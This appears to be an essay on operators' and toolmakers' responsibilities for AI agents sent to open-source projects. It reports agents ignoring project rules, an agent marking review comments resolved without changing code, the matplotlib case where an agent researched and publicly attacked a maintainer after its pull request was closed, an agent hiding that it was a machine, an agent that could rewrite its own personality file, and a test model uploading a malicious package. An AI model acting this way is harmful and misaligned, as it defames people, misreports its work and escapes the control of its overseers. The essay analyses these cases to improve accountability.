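llama.cpp has separate rules for agents that are helping a person. An earlier version of its instruction file told them not to write code for contributors at all. If a user asked for a fix, the agent was supposed to stop and guide her towards writing it herself. The later version lets an agent write code once the contributor has designed the solution and can explain it. If she asks the agent to open the pull request, it must first make her acknowledge that automated submissions can get her banned.

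Under these instructions, an agent should refuse some of its user's requests, but the instructions aren't always consistent. The later version allows an agent to commit changes if the user explicitly asks, but also includes the commit command in a list of things not to do.

The Apache Software Foundation advises addressing the agent directly, because telling a person to review the work doesn't stop the agent from posting it. Rust's maintainers limit this approach by requiring that any details in instruction files for agents also appear in the documentation for people, so a contributor who avoids AI can still find every rule.

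### Do agents obey?

Bitcoin Core's developers put a link to their policy in the pull request template, but willcl-ark expected most autonomous agents to miss it because GitHub's command-line tool probably doesn't show that text. Yang and colleagues likewise note that instruction files in general work only if tools read them and comply.

At AutoGPT, better guidelines and a wiki made no difference because agents didn't look for them. The team then added instructions for Claude, which Copilot and Codex ignored, and finally moved the rules to a shared AGENTS.md file. Agents followed the pull request template once the team added a warning that it would close any pull request that didn't match. The team had built software to close these pull requests but didn't need to use it.

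This is one maintainer's account and includes no figures. Filling in a template is also much easier than giving up on a task. Some agents at AutoGPT also marked reviewers' comments as resolved without changing any code. The team now requires a link to the commit that fixes the problem before an agent can resolve a comment.

Maintainers can't tell from their pull request queue how well llama.cpp's order works, because agents that obey it don't open pull requests. Maintainers see only the agents that missed or ignored it. Researchers could test the order by giving agents identical tasks in copies of a project with and without it, on a private code host, and counting how many open a pull request. They could also move the order between the contribution guide, the instruction file and the pull request template to distinguish agents that never saw it from those that read it and ignored it.

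## What the person who runs an agent owes a project

When an agent misses or ignores a project's instructions, the maintainers need someone who can correct it or switch it off. In February 2026, an agent published an attack on a matplotlib maintainer who had closed its pull request, and he had to appeal in public for the person running it to come forward.

### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, found a way to speed up a small part of it. He left the change for a newcomer and wrote it up as a "good first issue", with the solution and benchmark results. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts about the case, he says this took longer than making the change would have.

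On 10 February a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun opened a pull request for the issue. The account's website identified it as MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, which runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands there. OpenClaw had become popular only in late January, as Li recounts in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*. Shambaugh closed the pull request because matplotlib required a person in the loop and had reserved the issue for human newcomers.

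Within about eight hours, the agent had published a 1,100-word blog post about Shambaugh. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, it accused him of gatekeeping and said he had closed the pull request only because he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome. The agent linked to the post in a comment on the pull request and added, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh says the agent had researched him and that the post contained obvious factual errors.

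He replied that such personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see how the situation developed. The agent later published an apology, but the attack stayed online and the account kept sending code to other projects.

The maintainers eventually decided not to make the change at all, because the speed-up was fragile and depended on the machine. That undercuts the agent's complaint that prejudice had cost matplotlib a useful patch. Still, Shambaugh had the impression that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog, which suggests that the post did some damage.

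The news site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site retracted the story and the reporter apologised under his own name, whereas nobody had yet admitted to running MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh considers the site's response an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publication had a reputation to repair.

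### How the operator had set up the agent

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack, in a statement that Shambaugh quotes at length. The operator described "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open source scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

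The operator told the agent to schedule nearly all its own work. At set times it checked GitHub for mentions, looked for projects, copied their code, opened pull requests and replied to issues. It also kept a blog about its work so that the operator could read that instead of getting messages. When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered something like "you respond, dont ask me".

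A text file called SOUL.md set the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and instructed it to have strong opinions and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate" it. Its "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and it added that "everything else is fair game". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People usually need elaborate tricks to make a model behave badly, and this file contained none.

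The operator said that nobody had ordered the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator wrote only, "you should act more professional". The agent then ran for several more days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology to Shambaugh: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive.

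### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

His best evidence is that the account was active on GitHub day and night for 59 hours, a period that includes the pull request, the attack and the apology. The research and the long posts also came too quickly for a person to have produced them by hand, and they are written in a different style from the operator's misspelt statement.

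This makes the 5% scenario unlikely but does much less to distinguish between the other two, because an agent can run for 59 hours and still get one instruction from its operator in the eighth hour. Shambaugh said in a later interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society that someone could have steered the agent part of the time but clearly not all of it. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might produce such an attack by itself, but he also noted that an operator could easily have asked for it.

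Nobody can verify the operator's statement, so it can't settle the matter. One sentence reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", though the context suggests a missing "not". The agent's account also differs slightly from the operator's. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, the agent wrote that its operator had told it to work out issues with maintainers and not waste tokens on arguments. The operator mentioned only the remark about acting more professional. The agent may have invented its longer version.

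Even if the agent acted alone, it isn't clear who wrote the personality file. OpenClaw's default file contains an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and about free speech had appeared. Others could answer most of these questions from the agent's full session logs and the file's edit history, but the operator published neither.

Shambaugh argues that whether the agent acted alone or on its operator's orders matters little to potential targets, since both are bad news. But the difference affects what could have prevented the attack. If the agent acted alone, its operator could have stopped the attack by reading the agent's posts before publication. If the operator ordered it, a rule about checking the agent's work would have achieved nothing, and only the risk of being identified might have deterred the operator.

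### Other agents sent out unattended

MJ Rathbun was unusual for its reaction to a refusal, but other operators have also let agents loose on strangers' projects:

| Agent or pipeline | What it sent | What projects accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kai Gritun, February 2026 | Over 100 pull requests in about two weeks | 23 commits in 22 projects |
| zk0x's bounty hunter, May 2026 | 240 pull requests in a week to more than 30 repositories | 72, all in eight repositories |
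| The pipeline in *Speedrunning Open Source* | Pull requests to projects drawn from hundreds of repositories | 53, with 63 closed |

The GitHub profile of Kai Gritun, an AI agent, didn't identify it as one. A developer named Lawson found out only when the agent e-mailed him, according to a copy of a news article on longform.social. By then, projects including the development tool Nx had merged its code. The agent was using those merges to advertise paid services, Apostol reports in *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*. Some of its patches were evidently good enough to merge, but the maintainers didn't know who or what they were helping to build a reputation.

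The operator known as zk0x told an agent to find bounties, fix issues and earn money. "No human intervention. No code review from me," zk0x (2026) writes in *I Sent 240 PRs to Open Source Repos Using an AI Agent*. Projects closed 90 of the pull requests. If each took half an hour to reject, as at the photo-sorting program, maintainers spent 45 hours on them, while zk0x expected to pay about $70 a month for the server and the model. Maintainers may well have closed many of them faster. The article's figures also need some caution, since it reports five merges for one repository in its table and zero in its text.

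*Speedrunning Open Source* accepts responsibility for the pipeline and reports eight account blocks. Errors in the pipeline, such as working on an outdated issue or not reading the contribution guide, caused 39% of the closures.

Agents can also bother developers without sending any code. On Christmas Day 2025, agents in AI Village, an experiment by the non-profit Sage, had the goal of performing random acts of kindness. One used a commit to find the e-mail address of Rob Pike, a creator of the Go programming language, and sent him a thank-you note, which infuriated him. The agents sent similar messages to other well-known developers, as Willison (2025) reconstructs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*. Willison objects more to letting agents contact strangers without a person reviewing the message than to the mistakes agents make.

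Some operators mean harm from the start. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper describe an AI agent's malicious contributions to the open source repositories of the monitoring company Datadog.

### What GitHub's terms say about machine accounts

GitHub's terms of service, in the version effective 27 April 2026, allow only humans to create accounts. A person may set up a machine account, used only for automated tasks, but must accept the terms on its behalf, provide a valid e-mail address and take responsibility for what it does. Several people may direct the account, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Each person may have one free machine account in addition to a free personal one.

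An operator who runs an agent through a personal account is just as responsible. Under the terms, users are responsible for everything that happens under their account, for the content they post and for any harm that content causes, so an operator can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent wrote the post.

Another clause makes users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating AI output before they use it. It covers only output from AI features that GitHub or its affiliates provide, such as Copilot. It doesn't apply to an OpenClaw agent that runs on another company's model, although the agent's operator still has the general duties.

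An operator can follow GitHub's terms and still be unreachable to the projects that receive the agent's work. A real name is optional, and the e-mail address goes to GitHub. The account rules don't require a profile to name its owner or even to say that a machine runs the account.

The terms are also an agreement between GitHub and each user. They require an operator to cover certain legal claims against GitHub, but not to compensate maintainers for their lost time. GitHub writes in its summary that it "will not be involved" in disputes between users, though it can suspend an account at any time. Its separate rules prohibit automated bulk activity, meaningless pull requests, and excessive notifications, so a maintainer can report an agent that floods a project.

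### Before the agent submits anything

An operator's first duty is to be identifiable and reachable. MJ Rathbun's website at least identified it as an agent, but Shambaugh had no way to contact the person who could stop it. An agent's profile should state that a machine runs the account and give a contact address that the operator reads. The operator need not give a legal name, since open source contributors have long used pseudonyms. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but withheld them to avoid a witch hunt.

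The operator should also read a project's policy before the agent acts there. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now bars agents from interacting directly with the project, including by opening issues and pull requests or commenting. It also says maintainers will close AI-generated pull requests for good first issues, so submitting one breaks the rules even if the operator has checked the patch carefully. An agent can search for a policy, but if the text is unclear or missing, the operator has to ask.

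The operator should next check the agent's work. Matplotlib's guide forbids contributors from using AI output they don't fully understand or haven't verified. For the photo-sorting program, an operator would need to reproduce the crash, read the fix and try it on a file with an accented name. An operator who can't judge the code has no good reason to ask a volunteer to review it.

The amount an operator can check is also a sensible limit on how many pull requests their agent opens. If each one takes half an hour to check and another half hour to discuss with reviewers, an operator with five hours a week can handle five. At that rate, zk0x's 240 pull requests in one week would have needed 240 hours of attention, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

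Projects can cap what one account sends them, but only the operator knows how much the agent is sending to all projects. *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw* (Bathija, 2026) found a contributor who opened 106 pull requests in one day, typically three seconds apart. Much smaller bursts can worry maintainers too. *Don't be a slop cannon* describes its author testing several AI-assisted changes and sending them to a small journalism project within about an hour. A maintainer politely asked for one at a time, because the team couldn't review them that fast and had no way to know that the author had been careful.

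A high volume of contributions can be reasonable if enough people take responsibility for them. In the first week of a security programme with OpenAI, dozens of engineers used AI models to find bugs and worked with maintainers on them. They opened 64 pull requests and 51 issues across 19 projects, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). Some lone operators have sent more pull requests than this whole team, which could answer questions about the ones it sent.

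### When a maintainer replies

MJ Rathbun's operator delegated every conversation to the agent, so no one in the discussion could have calmed it down. Operators should answer reviewers themselves, as many projects already require. This can also help get a patch merged. In *Speedrunning Open Source*, an agent misread a review from the maintainer of Enzyme, a tool for calculating derivatives of programs, and fixed the wrong thing. After a reply that admitted the mistake and a proper look at the change, the maintainer merged it.

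A refusal should end the matter unless the maintainer invites another attempt. The maintainer of jellyfin-tui, a music player, rejected a fix from the same pipeline, which submitted it again the next day. The maintainer asked for no more pull requests, then blocked the account after receiving a third. An operator who thinks a refusal is mistaken can ask for an explanation, as Shambaugh suggested to MJ Rathbun.

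Operators also need to watch what an agent publishes outside the project. MJ Rathbun's operator used the blog to keep track of the agent, but posts there were public as soon as they appeared. The agent could have saved drafts for approval instead. Routine progress notes may not need approval, but a person should approve anything that criticises or contacts a named individual.

### Stopping the agent and repairing the harm

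The operator's last duty is to stop an agent that causes harm and repair the damage. AI Village's staff responded more quickly after the complaints about the Christmas e-mails. They told the agents to stop sending unsolicited messages, and co-creator Adam Binksmith explained the change publicly. He admitted they probably should have done it sooner, because agents had already e-mailed organisations during an earlier task. In two weeks that autumn, the agents had sent about 300 messages, most of which contained errors, though many went to invented addresses.

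In the matplotlib case, the operator should have paused the agent on the day of the attack. They could then have put a correction at the top of the post, apologised unconditionally, and withdrawn any unchecked pull requests to other projects. Deleting everything would have been a mistake, because Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record and researchers would have needed the logs to find out what had gone wrong.

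AI laboratories are operators too. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a model under test had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and the company later suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A laboratory is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous hobbyist because people know where to find it and it has staff who can investigate. But a laboratory owes a public repository's maintainers and users the same care as other operators do, because they never agreed to take part in its tests.

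### Operators who stay hidden

These duties work best for people who already want to behave well. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026) still lists the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun as unknown. A project can ban an agent's account, as has happened to other agents, but an anonymous operator loses little by starting again.

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable and require platforms to enforce all this. AI Frontiers similarly argues for agent IDs that tie an agent's actions to a registered identity, because people harmed by untraceable agents have no recourse. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, a proposed US law, would require providers to link each agent to its human operator, according to Paubox. But the bill is mainly about letting people use agents of their choice on very large platforms, and Davis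 Wright Tremaine (2026) lists liability for agents' unauthorised or mistaken actions among the questions the bill leaves open.

Registration would help most with careless operators who use mainstream services. It would help less with someone who runs a freely available model on a home computer and doesn't register it. A code host could refuse unregistered agents, but it would first have to recognise them. As a compromise, hosts could verify the owners of declared machine accounts, keep their names private, and guarantee that maintainers' messages reach them. This would protect pseudonymous operators from harassment, but it still wouldn't cover undeclared agents.

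Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, according to JD Supra's *When AI Agents Misbehave*. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, argues more broadly that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them.

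Removing a defence doesn't give anyone a legal claim, though. Someone defamed by an agent would still have to find the operator and prove the case. A maintainer who has lost an afternoon to bad pull requests probably has no claim worth pursuing. A ban is therefore still the only realistic penalty for most of the harm described here.

### What toolmakers could prevent

Some tools make it easy to skip these duties. ContribAI finds repositories, writes fixes and submits pull requests without a person approving each one, according to Openflows' *ContribAI* (2026). It reviews its own work, but that doesn't give a project anyone to talk to. If toolmakers design software to submit changes to strangers' projects unattended, it seems fair to expect them to help prevent the predictable problems.

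An agent tool could require a person's approval before the agent first posts to a project that its user doesn't control. The tool could also look for an AI policy, label the account as automated, limit submissions across all projects and keep a log. These controls should be built into the software that runs the model. MJ Rathbun's main restraint was a sentence in a personality file, which the agent could rewrite.

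Technical limits also have gaps. Willison first thought AI Village should have disabled its agents' e-mail accounts instead of just telling them not to use them. He then realised that an agent with unrestricted use of a computer could open a new account elsewhere. To prevent this, a toolmaker would have to restrict which sites the agent can post to, and some users would object that this defeats the purpose of an autonomous assistant.

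Model providers can refuse harmful requests, and Shambaugh believes ChatGPT and Claude would have refused to write the attack if asked through their ordinary websites. But MJ Rathbun's operator split the work among several providers, so each saw only part of what the agent was doing. The maker of the agent software is better placed to add an approval step, because every action passes through that software whichever model the agent uses.

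Such safeguards won't stop someone who intends to cause harm, because users can remove them from open source software. They could still stop many careless operators, who tend to keep the default settings. An operator who switches off an approval step bears most of the blame if the agent then attacks a maintainer, but the tool's makers share the blame if it never had an approval step.
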